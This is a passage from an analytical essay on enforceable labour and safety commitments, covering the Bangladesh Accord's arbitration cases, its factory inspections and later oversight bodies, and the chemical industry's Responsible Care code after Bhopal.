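The Accord's arbitration clause was badly drafted. Roger Alford, who had long argued for using arbitration to protect workers' rights, listed its faults in Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)* (2013). The clause did not specify which country's law governed the contract. It also did not name a seat, the place whose arbitration law applies and whose courts supervise the proceedings, so the unions had no obvious court to turn to if a brand refused to take part. Finally, it did not adopt any arbitration rules. It referred instead to the UNCITRAL Model Law, a United Nations text designed for legislatures to copy into national law, which Alford had never seen anyone use as a set of rules.

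Alford also doubted whether a steering committee decision would count as an award under the New York Convention. If it did not, unions that won before the committee might have to appeal their own victory to get an award a court could enforce. The right to arbitrate seemed to cover only breaches of the contract, not injuries to third parties. If so, some of the American retailers' fears about liability had less basis. Still, Alford guessed that the parties would "muddle through".

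The accord's steering committee adopted procedures in 2013 and 2014 that called for the UNCITRAL Arbitration Rules, a ready-made code that covers matters such as the choice of arbitrators. In the first cases, the brands argued that these internal procedures were incompatible with the accord and could not change it. But they agreed to use the same rules "for the purposes of the current dispute only". Both sides accepted The Hague as the seat and the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental body there that administers cases, as registry. They never agreed on the governing law. The unions argued for Dutch law and the brands for Bangladeshi law, and the cases ended before the arbitrators had to choose, according to *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (Levine and Ambast, 2020).

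The unions were lucky, because a brand determined to resist could have used the gaps in the accord to fight for months over where, and under what rules, it had to appear. The agreement that replaced the accord in 2018 specified Dutch law, The Hague, the Permanent Court of Arbitration and the UNCITRAL rules, and allowed mediation before arbitration.

Later agreements have extended the contract. In November 2023, the brands and unions renewed their commitments for three years, with an automatic renewal for three more (International Accord, 2023). A Bangladeshi body now runs the inspections, but the *CSSP Bangladesh Agreement* (International Accord, 2023) leaves enforcement of the brands' commitments to the steering committee of the International Accord, the successor to the Bangladesh Accord. By September 2026, 300 brands and retailers had signed the International Accord.

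### The two cases of 2016

IndustriALL and UNI began the first arbitration on 8 July 2016 and the second on 11 October, each against a global fashion brand. They alleged that the brands had breached Article 12 by not requiring suppliers to finish repairs on time, and Article 22 by not making the repairs affordable. Both brands strongly denied the allegations.

Each complaint had already gone through the steering committee, which appointed one investigator from the brands' side and one from the unions' side. In the second case, the investigators agreed that the company had no systematic way of managing its duties under the accord until early 2016, but they could not agree on what to recommend. The committee split three to three, and the neutral chair declined to vote. The committee had also been unable to decide the first complaint on its merits.

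The accord allowed an appeal against a decision the committee took by majority vote, and the brands argued that the tie was not a decision, so there was nothing to appeal. Because the chair did not vote, this reading would have let the three company members block any complaint by voting together. The arbitrators rejected it. As Desierto (2017) relates in *A Model for Business and Human Rights through International Arbitration*, they reasoned that unions facing a tie could then have reached arbitration only if one of their own representatives agreed to "cross the floor" and vote against them. They saw no sense in letting a party appeal after losing a vote but not after a tie. They added that they could examine the facts and the law afresh, which answered another of Alford's doubts, that they might be limited to checking the committee's work for errors. The tribunal told the parties of its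 decision in May 2017 and published its reasons that September in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017).

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 3* (2017) records that the unions wanted each brand to pay the full estimated cost of all unfinished repairs into an account held by a neutral party. They also wanted hazard pay of at least 30% of normal pay for everyone who had worked in a factory after its repair deadline. The hazard pay alone could have been expensive. For a hypothetical factory with 1,000 workers earning $3 a day, a one-year delay would have added almost $330,000 at the 30% rate. The arbitrators told both sides to argue about whether such payments were available and how to calculate them, but postponed any calculation.

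The unions' arbitration cases against two brands both settled before the hearing due in March 2018. On 7 November 2017 the arbitrators ordered the parties to hand over documents by 21 November. The first brand and the unions suspended their case on 23 November and settled on 15 December. The second brand received a further ruling on documents on 10 January 2018 and settled on 18 January, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2018). The prospect of disclosure may have persuaded the brands to pay, but the negotiations were private and the approaching hearing would have had a similar effect.

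The second brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund that supports the unions' work in supply chains (IndustriALL, *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand*, 2018). The first settlement's terms are secret, although the unions said that it too provided substantial money for repairs. The $2 million is at most about $13,000 per factory, a small fraction of the $500,000 or more that experts had expected full repairs to cost. The comparison is rough because many repairs were complete by 2018 and other brands shared the same factories, but it suggests that the brand was not paying most of the repair bill.

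IndustriALL reported that none of the second brand's known suppliers had finished their repairs when the case began. It said one factory went from about 50% complete to more than 90% in the following year, and credited the case for that progress. But factories across the programme were making repairs during that year, and many of this brand's other suppliers were still near 50%.

The parties suspended the cases until the brands had met certain conditions, which were due by 30 April 2018. They could instead have asked the tribunal to record each settlement as an award, which a court could have enforced. Either side could restart the proceedings after 15 May, so the unions still had some recourse if a brand broke its promise. In June the parties reported that both brands had done what they agreed, and on 17 July the tribunal closed the cases.

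### What two settlements can prove

Arbitrators ruled that a tied committee cannot block a claim, but they did not decide whether either company had broken the accord, how hard a brand must press a late factory, or how much money Article 22 required. No court had to enforce an award, so the New York Convention stage of the procedure remains untested.

The cases do establish that the unions could pursue a company that denied everything, get within two months of a hearing, and obtain a settlement that included money for repairs. IndustriALL's general secretary, Valter Sanches, called the second settlement proof that legally binding mechanisms could hold multinational companies to account. His claim is reasonable, though a company that expected to win might also settle to avoid the cost and the risk of exposure.

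The procedure was slow and expensive, which probably limited who could use it. The first case took 17 months to settle, and the hearing was scheduled for March 2018, two months before the five-year accord expired. The unions paid €150,000 in initial deposits, and their lawyers, Covington & Burling, worked for free. Croucher and colleagues doubt that local unions could have brought such cases, because only the global federations had the staff and the connections.

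The public also never learned who the brands were. The brands wanted even the existence of the arbitrations kept secret, warning of irreparable damage to their reputations, while the unions wanted to publish the names and most of the documents. The arbitrators found a public interest in the accord, which covered more than 1,600 factories and two million workers, but noted that its terms made the links between particular brands and factories confidential. They allowed the Permanent Court of Arbitration to publish basic information and edited rulings without the brands' names.

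Croucher and colleagues argue that legal enforcement worked mainly by threatening brands' reputations. Anonymity surely weakened that threat, since shoppers and investors cannot punish a company they cannot identify. Some of the threat may have remained, because trying to enforce an award in a national court would probably have revealed the company's name. There is also a case for the compromise. Levine, who had been the tribunal's secretary, and Ambast point out that more than 180 brands signed the 2018 agreement in its first months, and they conclude that the arbitrations had not put companies off. That was fewer than the 220 in July 2015, but the new agreement had only just begun and brands had other reasons to hesitate.

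### What the American retailers signed instead

The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety also described its *Members Agreement* as legally binding, but only its member companies were parties to it. If a retailer neglected its duties, only the other members were entitled to object under the contract.

The duties were also looser. Each member promised not to buy from any factory that the member "has deemed to be unsafe", whereas under the Bangladesh Accord an inspector independent of the brands decided which repairs were necessary. Members could choose whether to offer factories cheap loans for repairs, and on what terms. The agreement stated that responsibility for safety ultimately rested with Bangladesh, its government and its people.

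The Alliance aimed to raise about $50 million over five years. Some members were to contribute $1 million a year, twice the most that any company paid towards running the accord, so stinginess does not explain the difference between the Alliance and the accord. The retailers were willing to spend a fixed sum on a programme they controlled, but they did not accept an open-ended duty to make repairs affordable, or let unions take them to arbitration over it.

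Labour rights groups calculated that a large company which withdrew from the Alliance would owe only its share of administrative costs, around $5 million, as Common Dreams' *Critics Blast US Retailers' Corporate-Dominated Factory Safety Sham* (2013) reported. Richard Trumka, president of the American union federation AFL-CIO, said that a member which broke its commitments faced nothing worse than expulsion. Both the groups and Trumka opposed the Alliance, but their reading is consistent with its contract, which gave outsiders no rights.

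The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety responded to criticism with its *Members Agreement Amendment 1* (2014), which required members, from 1 April 2014, to make their factories respect a worker's right to refuse work that posed an imminent and serious danger to life. The Bangladesh Accord had included a broader right from the start, covering any building that a worker had reasonable justification to think unsafe.

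## How the Bangladesh Accord inspected factories, and what changed

Workers can refuse to enter a dangerous building only if they know it is dangerous. The cracks at Rana Plaza were visible, but it usually takes an engineer to find an overloaded column or a badly earthed switchboard. By April 2017 the Accord employed more than 100 engineers, according to its *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2017).

### One factory's path through the system

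Each signatory to the Bangladesh Accord had to list the factories that supplied it, even if other signatories used the same ones. According to the accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2016), the programme covered any factory that was making a signatory's goods, had an order waiting, had made such goods in the past year without the brand delisting it, or was on a brand's list of approved suppliers. A public register gave each factory's address, its number of storeys and workers, and the number of signatories that bought from it, but did not name them.

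Engineers then inspected the building for fire, electrical and structural faults. The structural check was a one-day visual inspection, which could show that a building needed closer study but not that it was sound. If the engineers suspected a weakness, the factory had to hire a structural engineer to test the concrete, measure the loads and design the strengthening work. The testing and design took about 45 days. The factory could start strengthening the building only after the accord's engineers approved the results, which usually took four to six reviews.

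The accord's engineers recommended evacuating any building that seemed in imminent danger of collapse. A panel of four engineers reviewed each recommendation, one from the accord, one from the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, and two from the government and the national engineering university. The panel could overturn a recommendation only if all four agreed, so neither the government nor the factory's other customers could reopen a building over the accord's objection. By March 2018 the accord had found 50 such buildings (Anner 2018, *Binding Power*).

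In less urgent cases, the engineers sent their reports to the owner, the brands and the workers' representatives. The owner and the brands drew up a plan that listed each repair, its deadline and how they would pay for it, and the chief inspector had to approve it. The accord published the plan and the reports, so every brand could see what the engineers had found. Before 2013, the brands had kept their audit results to themselves. Maquila Solidarity Network notes that the accord's reports appeared in English and Bangla and included photographs of the hazards.

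Engineers returned every three or four months and counted a repair as complete only after they had checked it. About 23% of the repairs that factories reported were missing or inadequate. Workers could also report problems between visits. In July 2017 a safety committee member at the Unique Designers factory complained that managers had fired them for serving on the committee. The accord investigated, upheld the complaint and made the factory take the worker back.

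### Warnings and the loss of orders

A factory that fell too far behind on repairs or refused to cooperate went through three stages. The accord first notified it of the failure. If that did not work, the brands sent warning letters and the accord called the managers and brands to a meeting about what to repair, by when, and how to pay for it. If the factory still did not comply, every signatory had to stop buying from it and any others with the same owner, and the accord published the supplier's name.

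By April 2017 the accord had started this process against 578 suppliers. Of these, 192 had done enough to leave it, 71 had lost their orders and the rest were still at one of the two warning stages. The number that had lost their orders reached 133 in 2019, according to Just Style, a trade publication.

The threat to cut off factories was serious because more than 200 competing brands would carry it out together. It did not depend on the unions' right to take brands to arbitration. Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, reports that the Alliance, which gave unions no such right, suspended 179 factories in five and a half years, although it covered only 600 to 700. That was a much larger share than the accord cut off. Brands can evidently punish their suppliers together without letting outsiders enforce the agreement. The right to arbitration was meant to make the brands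 keep their own promises, above all the promise to help pay for repairs.

### Who paid

The brands paid for the inspectors through annual fees. The factories neither chose nor paid the inspectors, and no single brand could direct them. This arrangement meets the definition of independent inspection, although the brands held half the votes on the committee that hired the chief inspector.

*The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020) reports that factory owners paid for most of the repairs. Signatory brands had officially reported assistance in only 14 cases by November 2015 and 58 by April 2017, when the accord had published repair plans for 1,472 factories. The true number was probably higher, because some factories described themselves as self-financing while receiving better prices, advance payments or guaranteed orders. The union and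 company members of the steering committee agreed that assistance was under-reported, but disagreed about whether a shortage of money was a major cause of delay.

Earlier work by Anner, Bair and Blasi linked falling clothing prices to weaker workers' rights, and Anner later found that prices kept falling after the Rana Plaza collapse. In a survey of 223 Bangladeshi factories, the average price of a garment fell from $5.03 in 2011 to $4.64 in 2016, and profit margins shrank by 13.3%. In American import data, the price of Bangladeshi cotton trousers fell by 13% after the collapse. Cheaper cotton cannot explain all of this, because trouser prices fell by 11% between 2015 and 2017 while cotton prices rose by 22%.

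Owners had reason to understate their prices and profits, though the import data are consistent with what they reported. The survey did not compare accord brands' suppliers with other factories, so it cannot show whether those brands paid more than their competitors. It does show that any extra money for safety was not enough to stop prices from falling overall. Managers interviewed for LSE Blogs said they had "no choice" but to comply if they wanted to keep their buyers.

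### How much the factories repaired

The accord finished inspecting its first 1,100 factories in September 2014 and added others as brands listed new suppliers. The counts below come from the accord's own reports and, for 2018, from Anner.

| Date | Factories | Faults found | Share that engineers confirmed as repaired | Suppliers cut off so far | Factories behind schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
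| November 2015 | 1,326 inspected | 95,293 | 29% | 7 | 1,182 |
| April 2017 | 1,524 inspected | 126,560 | 64% | 71 | 1,360 |
| March 2018 | 1,621 covered | 131,953 | 74% | 96 | 1,247 |

By 2018 the factories covered by the Accord employed more than 2.5 million people. The number of known faults kept growing, partly because new factories joined and partly because engineers found more on return visits, as the first inspections had been quick and some hazards were new.

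Most factories missed their deadlines. The accord counted a factory as late if a single repair was overdue, which exaggerates the problem. In April 2017, more than half of the late factories had reported or completed over 75% of their original repairs. But 1,184 of the 1,360 late factories had had their first inspection more than two years earlier. Even among H&M's most trusted suppliers, campaigners who checked in May 2016 found that most still lacked safe fire exits, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *The Accord on Safety*. Cutting off every late factory would have stopped most of the signatories' production in Bangladesh, so a missed deadline led to a warning far more often than to a loss of orders.

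Factories finished the simple repairs first. In 2013, 97% of them had exits that could be locked or blocked with a folding gate, and nearly all had fixed this by March 2018. By then, factories had reported or completed 87% of electrical repairs but only 71% of structural ones, and 823 factories still lacked a fire alarm system that met the required standard. Locked exits had trapped workers in earlier fires, so removing the gates was probably worth more than its cost suggests.

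The Bangladeshi government's own enforcement is a rough comparison. Since 2013 the law had required factories with 50 or more workers to have a joint safety committee of workers and managers. By mid-2017 only 210 of the 1,549 factories under government supervision had formed one, according to the research network J-PAL.

### What happened to workers

Bossavie and colleagues tried to measure how workers fared overall, which repair counts do not show, using six rounds of Bangladesh's national labour survey from 2003 to 2016. They compared garment workers with a weighted mix of workers in other industries whose pay and conditions had followed similar trends before the collapse. They treated any gap that opened after April 2013 as the estimated effect.

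Working conditions, measured by an index covering benefits, health and safety, improved by 0.45 standard deviations. Women's wages were about 20% above the comparison group's in late 2013, equal in 2015 and at least 20% lower in 2016. By 2016, women were also working 3.4 hours a week longer than the comparison group. They also seemed less likely to have a written contract, but that result is weaker because the two groups' trends before 2013 did not match. Men's wages were close to the comparison group's by 2015. One explanation is that factories recovered the cost of better conditions by paying workers less, and that improving conditions cost more for women than for men.

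The study covers garment workers generally, including those in factories that neither programme inspected. It measures the combined effect of everything that followed the collapse, including a higher minimum wage and changes in what retailers bought. It therefore cannot show that the accord lowered anyone's pay, but it is a good reason to look beyond building safety when judging the response to Rana Plaza.

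Boudreau's randomised trial isolates the effect of one measure, enforcing the law on safety committees, though in Alliance factories rather than the accord's. The Alliance agreed to introduce its enforcement programme in stages, and Boudreau randomly assigned 41 factories to start at once and 43 to wait. Together they employed almost 92,000 people. In the first group, committee members had two days of training, and for six months the Alliance checked whether the committees met, assessed risks and carried out their other legal duties.

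After about five months, the committees in the first group were more active, and their factories scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on an index of safety conditions and awareness. In the 62 factories with usable clinic records, the share of workers seeking treatment was 15 to 16% lower. Official injury registers showed slightly more injuries, mostly minor ones. Boudreau attributes this to better reporting, which is plausible because a stronger committee makes it easier to report an injury. Wages, employment and productivity did not fall.

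The gains were small and concentrated in well-managed factories, and the difference in the safety index was no longer statistically significant some months later. Badly managed factories did not improve, and their workers reported lower job satisfaction. No worker died in any of the 84 factories during the trial, so it could not measure the effect on deaths, which both programmes mainly aimed to prevent. The Alliance helped pay for the research but could not veto its publication.

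Factory closures are harder to interpret. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff*, a study summarised by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, also uses a weighted comparison group. It estimates that the response to the disaster left Bangladesh with 33.3% fewer garment factories by 2016, and 28.3% fewer garment jobs by 2017, than it would otherwise have had. Bossavie and colleagues found a drop in registered factories but no noticeable decline in total garment employment. Both findings can be true, because employment had been growing very fast and could level off without shrinking. The number of jobs lost depends on how fast the industry would otherwise have grown, which nobody can observe. Some of the factories that closed were presumably the ones inspectors most wanted to close.

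### Factories that nobody inspected

The programme reached only the factories that signatories listed. Many large suppliers passed work to small subcontractors, often in buildings not designed for industry. Bossavie and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2015, 54% of Bangladesh's garment factories were unregistered and sold only indirectly to foreign buyers. Experts generally thought conditions in these factories were worse. The Independent Institute, another free-market think tank, estimates that the accord and the Alliance together covered about 40% of factories and 75% of workers. On those figures, a quarter of workers were not covered, and they probably included many of those at greatest risk.

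The accord could not easily have fixed this by itself. Its leverage came from the signatories' orders, and brands had no orders to withdraw from a subcontractor they did not know about. Reaching those factories would have required a government inspectorate.

### Opposition and the transfer to local control

In 2017 the signatories negotiated a three-year successor to the 2013 agreement. It took effect on 1 June 2018 and was meant to prepare a national regulator to take over. More than 190 brands eventually signed. Ted Southall, a brand representative on the steering committee, said in IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord will continue until government is ready* that no fully resourced national body yet existed.

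The government and the Bangladesh Garment Manufacturers and Exporters Association (BGMEA), the main factory owners' group, replied that they no longer needed the accord. Some owners whose factories had lost their orders also went to court. Clean Clothes Campaign reported that an April 2019 ruling by the country's Appellate Court meant the accord might have to close its Dhaka office. The campaigners argued that the government was not ready to take over 1,688 factories, because its two public databases contradicted each other and had no information on follow-up inspections.

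In *Accord Update* (July 2018), Nova and Gutierrez assured American universities, whose licensed clothing came partly from Bangladesh, that the brands had enormous leverage and that "as long as they want the program to continue, it will continue." This was half right, because foreign brands could threaten any single factory, but their inspectors needed the state's permission to work in the country. On 8 May 2019 the steering committee signed a memorandum with the BGMEA that let the accord operate for 281 more days and then hand its work in Bangladesh to a new body.

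The new body, the RMG Sustainability Council (RMG stands for ready-made garments), took over on 1 June 2020. According to Fair Wear's *Update on RMG Sustainability Council RSC in Bangladesh* (2020), it kept the accord's rules, its practice of publishing inspection results, and every factory's list of outstanding repairs. Unions had held half the votes on the accord's committee, but on the council's board, unions, brands and factory owners each hold a third.

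The council inspected factories, but only the 2018 agreement gave unions a contract they could enforce against brands, and it was due to expire in 2021. When talks began that year, the brands tried to back away from an earlier promise of a new international agreement, according to Clean Clothes Campaign. After long negotiations and a public campaign, they signed the International Accord, which took effect on 1 September 2021 and allowed for programmes in other countries. The Pakistan Accord began on 1 January 2023, more than a decade after the Karachi fire. In November 2023 a new framework agreement brought the Bangladesh and Pakistan programmes together. The Pakistan Accord had an initial term of three years and was still operating in September 2026.

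### The council's record

Clean Clothes Campaign's *Backsliding Toward Disaster?* (2025), a memo by the labour groups that signed the accord as witnesses, reports that the council cut off 24 factories in 2021, 17 in 2022, 12 in 2023 and five in the first ten months of 2024. The procedure had also become more lenient. The RMG Sustainability Council (2022) allows its chief safety officer to postpone the final stage for a factory that has made 90% of its original repairs or shows willingness to finish. The campaigners object that nearly every factory meets the 90% test and that the remaining 10% may include the fire alarms.

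The council's procedure also favours factories in one way that may be fair. If a factory says it cannot afford the repairs and asks its buyers for help, the council suspends the sanctions until the brands pay, the factory finds the money, or the accord's committee dismisses the request. This gives a brand that wants its supplier to make the repairs a reason to settle how they will be funded.

Fewer cut-offs need not mean weaker enforcement, since most of the worst suppliers may already have improved or gone. The memo's evidence on exports is a clearer sign of weaker enforcement. Under the 2019 memorandum, brands no longer had to drop all of an owner's factories at once. In return, the owners' associations promised to withdraw a customs permit within four weeks from any factory that the council cut off. They missed that deadline in every case up to June 2023 and took more than 13 months on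 average. The brands were then supposed to drop all of the owner's factories, but the council never required it.

Customs records showed that at least 44 of the 57 factories cut off by October 2024 were still exporting more than 60 days later. At least 13 were supplying signatories of the International Accord, and the council had reinstated none of them. Those signatories were contractually required to stop buying from these factories, so on this evidence the unions could have pursued them. The source of these figures also favored giving unions half the votes again, but the shipment records do not depend on that opinion.

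Boiler inspections are a test of whether outside pressure still works. The 2013 agreement did not cover boilers, but after a deadly explosion in 2017, the accord's committee voted in 2019 to include them. The BGMEA's president, Rubana Huq, responded that "self-monitoring must begin," and factories refused to cooperate. The council launched its own programme in December 2020, but four years later it had completed inspections at only 265 of 1,476 factories. In January 2025, a boiler exploded at HDF Apparels and injured at least 30 people. The council had never reported inspecting it. By then, the campaigners and the Bangladeshi unions had persuaded the council to hire 27 more engineers.

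Inspections then sped up. By June 2026 the RMG Sustainability Council had inspected boilers at 1,302 factories and found critical faults in 641 boilers, according to its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). Factories had repaired about half of the faulty boilers and shut down the rest, at least temporarily.

According to the International Accord, the Bangladesh programme covered 1,766 factories, 2.8 million workers and 248 brands at the end of September 2026. Clean Clothes Campaign listed Walmart, Amazon, IKEA and Nike among the large companies that had not joined. A second three-year term began on 1 November 2026 under the 2023 agreement's renewal clause.

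The council's June report listed 156,325 faults, 81% of them confirmed as repaired. That share is seven percentage points higher than in March 2018, but the comparison is loose because many factories have joined or left since then. The confirmed share was only a little over half for fire alarms, and also for sprinklers and other fire suppression systems.

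## Chemical companies after Bhopal: an industry code, then law

The brands in the Bangladesh Accord stopped buying from factories that fell too far behind on repairs. The American chemical industry's trade association also threatened to expel companies that broke its code, Responsible Care, but it expelled none for at least a decade. The code is still useful evidence about voluntary promises because a 1986 law made American plants report their toxic emissions, so economists could check whether companies that had promised to pollute less did so.

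### The Bhopal leak and the industry's shared reputation

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid used to make pesticides, at a plant in Bhopal in central India. The reaction sent a cloud of gas over the city. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* puts the deaths at between 3,000 and 10,000, and other estimates reach 20,000. The disaster is the deadliest industrial accident on record. In 1989 Union Carbide settled the Indian government's claims for $470 million.

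The leak hurt chemical companies that had no part in it. Insurers grew reluctant to cover any business that handled chemicals, even one that posed no danger to the public. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's own polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

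Barnett and King compare the industry's reputation to a shared fishery, which one careless user can ruin for everyone. Outsiders cannot see how well a company runs its plants, so they judge it partly by the latest accident at another company. Regulators, insurers and campaigners may then punish the whole industry. Every company would therefore gain if all of them behaved better, or if the public believed they did.

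To test the idea, Barnett and King studied 735 companies with chemical operations and 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal. They measured how far other companies' share prices departed from what the wider market predicted in the five days after each accident. Before Bhopal, an average accident, which injured three or four workers, cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of the code, it cost them about 1.1%. The company responsible typically lost 1.4% over the whole period. Only about 4% of the observations date from before Bhopal, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but an increase is consistent with what managers were saying at the time.

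### The Canadian origins of Responsible Care

The code began in Canada before Bhopal. In 1983 the federal government asked 12 chemical industry leaders to study how it should regulate the industry. Jean Bélanger, president of the Canadian producers' association, used the occasion to ask member companies to sign a statement of principles, according to the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *History of Responsible Care® Canada*. The principles appeared in February 1984, ten months before the leak, and the association launched Responsible Care in 1985. Like the clothing brands in 2013, the chemical industry already had a text when disaster struck, but companies had written this one, and it gave unions, neighbours and customers no right to enforce it.

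The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American trade group now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified the code in October 1989. In the late 1990s the association had about 180 member companies, which produced most of the industry's output. Each had to accept the code to be a member.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox describe the industry code's ten guiding principles and six sets of management practices, which contained more than 100 practices. The six sets covered relations with neighbours and emergency planning, pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, and the handling of products by suppliers and customers. The practices concerned companies' actions rather than their results. The pollution practices, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without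 saying how much. King and Lenox note that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

Each year, member companies assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by their chief executive. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, companies at first had no deadline for carrying out the practices, and only a consultant who added up the results knew how each company was doing. In 1996 the association's board set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began giving a committee the names of companies that lagged behind. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure.

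The early code met none of the four requirements for a binding commitment. It also did little to make companies more open with their neighbours, which was one of its main promises. In 1992 campaigners from the Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 members' plants with nine questions about their policies. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered all nine questions, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014).

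### What happened to members' pollution

King and Lenox published the first large test of the code in 2000. They used data on 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, taken from the federal Toxics Release Inventory, which records each plant's toxic emissions. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was and compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size and type. The code had 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and they owned about a third of the plants.

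Members improved more slowly than other companies in the main analysis. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they warned against concluding that the code did harm. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by almost half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about the same pace.

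This kind of comparison cannot easily separate the effect of membership from differences between the companies that join and those that don't. Members may have had harder problems to fix, or may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier at the start. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to separate the two using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They looked for factors that influence whether a company joins but don't directly affect how much a particular plant pollutes. For instance, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might push Dow to join but would not directly clean up a Dow plant in Louisiana.

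Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the code. Emissions across all the plants were falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals about four years of progress. The size of the effect is uncertain, because an earlier draft of their paper, with 2,735 plants, mostly found no difference, and increases of 7 to 9% under some assumptions. Neither version found that the code led the average member to cut its pollution.

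### Why accidents may have fallen when pollution did not

The same two economists found a much more favourable result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies, again from 1988 to 2001, and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 such accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. The estimated reduction was 86% for accidents involving chemical processes or breaches of safety rules related to the code.

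The evidence that the code reduced accidents in its early years is moderate, and the size of the reduction is very uncertain. Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 a year per 100 against 1.12, according to slides in which Finger and Gamper-Rabindran presented the work. The estimated reduction of 2.99 implies that without the code members would have had 4.31, almost four times the rate at other plants. This estimate depends on the assumption that the law's demands on a company's air pollution affected whether it joined but not its accident rate. A simpler method, which matched members' plants with similar ones outside, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The study found no significant effect on fatal accidents.

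If both results are right, the most likely explanation is that companies had a financial reason to prevent accidents. An accident stops production, injures staff, and brings lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, so a company gains from preventing one even if its competitors do nothing. Prevention can be fairly cheap when accidents come from inattention. Responsible Care made chief executives sign safety reports and answer questions about safety at regional meetings with their peers, and it required plants to audit themselves. Workers also had good reason to cooperate, since they risked injury.

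Cutting emissions often means redesigning a process or buying equipment to treat waste. The law did not limit some of the chemicals in the inventory, so a company might earn nothing from paying to release less of them. On this reading, a code without penalties can draw managers' attention to measures that are already profitable, but it cannot make them spend heavily on unprofitable ones. Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause would also have been expensive to keep.

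### Why weak companies joined, and who benefited

King and Lenox found that companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. A poor performer has a lot to gain from membership, because it can answer accusations of negligence from campaigners or a court by saying it follows the same code as Dow and DuPont. As long as outsiders cannot check whether members follow the code, it makes weak and strong companies look alike, an effect King and Lenox call a "smoke screen".

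Larger companies, those more concentrated in chemicals, and those whose names or brands business students recognised were also more likely to join. They had the most to lose from the industry's bad name, so supporting the code could be worthwhile for them even if others did less than their share. King and Lenox found no rush of dirty companies to join after 1990, and no exodus of clean ones.

Non-members benefited too. After 1989, an average accident caused only a negligible fall in other companies' share prices. Barnett and King traced this improvement to accidents at members' plants, which now lowered other companies' share prices less. Members were no better protected from other companies' accidents than non-members were. A company that stayed out was therefore a free rider, getting the same protection as members without sharing the cost of their safety efforts.

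Barnett and King think the code reassured investors through communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours, the association spent millions on advertising, and large companies helped small ones respond to emergencies. Barnett and King did not measure any of this directly. New safety laws arrived in the same years and may also have reassured investors. Still, the study's result fits the pollution studies. A code can repair an industry's reputation without changing much of the conduct that damaged it, so a recovery in public confidence is a poor test of whether a code works.

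### What outside certification added

The association introduced outside reviews in stages. From 1994, members could volunteer for a visit by a team of industry managers and local residents. The team checked whether a company had plans, such as one for transport accidents, but not whether they worked. The company owned the report and decided who saw it. About half the members had been reviewed by July 2000. When the campaigners repeated their telephone test in 1998, only 25% of plants were willing and able to give the information the code required.

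By then the published research was embarrassing the association. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King claims that a federal report found his work with Lenox had directly helped bring about reform. In June 2002 the association voted to require members to be certified by an outside auditor. Members had to start obtaining certification in 2005, finish by the end of 2007, and renew it every three years.

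Two studies compared members with other companies before and after the change, and neither found an effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants owned by 566 companies between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant change in how likely or how severe accidents were. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) looked at emissions from 821 plants over the same years and found no discernible effect, although an earlier version of the work had found a fall in emissions.

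Serious accidents are rare, so the accident study could have missed a modest improvement. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues suggest that there was little left to gain, because in data from 1995 onwards members no longer had significantly fewer accidents than other companies. Either the benefit had faded or the rest of the industry had caught up. A lack of room for further gains cannot explain the emissions result, since the code had never reduced pollution. A better explanation is that companies hired their own auditors, who certified management systems rather than emissions. Certification also gave outsiders no right to complain, and courts and arbitrators had no role in it.

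Chemical distributors and American nuclear operators went further because they could rely on pressure from outside their membership, from suppliers in the first case and the state in the second. Chemical manufacturers had promised to check the distributors who handled their products, and could switch to others. The distributors' association therefore adopted a code with compulsory outside audits, which spared its members a separate inspection by every supplier. Nash reports that the association expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing a review of their policies, and nine more after 1998 for refusing on-site audits. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear operators founded an institute to inspect one another. It twice passed its findings to the federal nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

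### The laws that did bind

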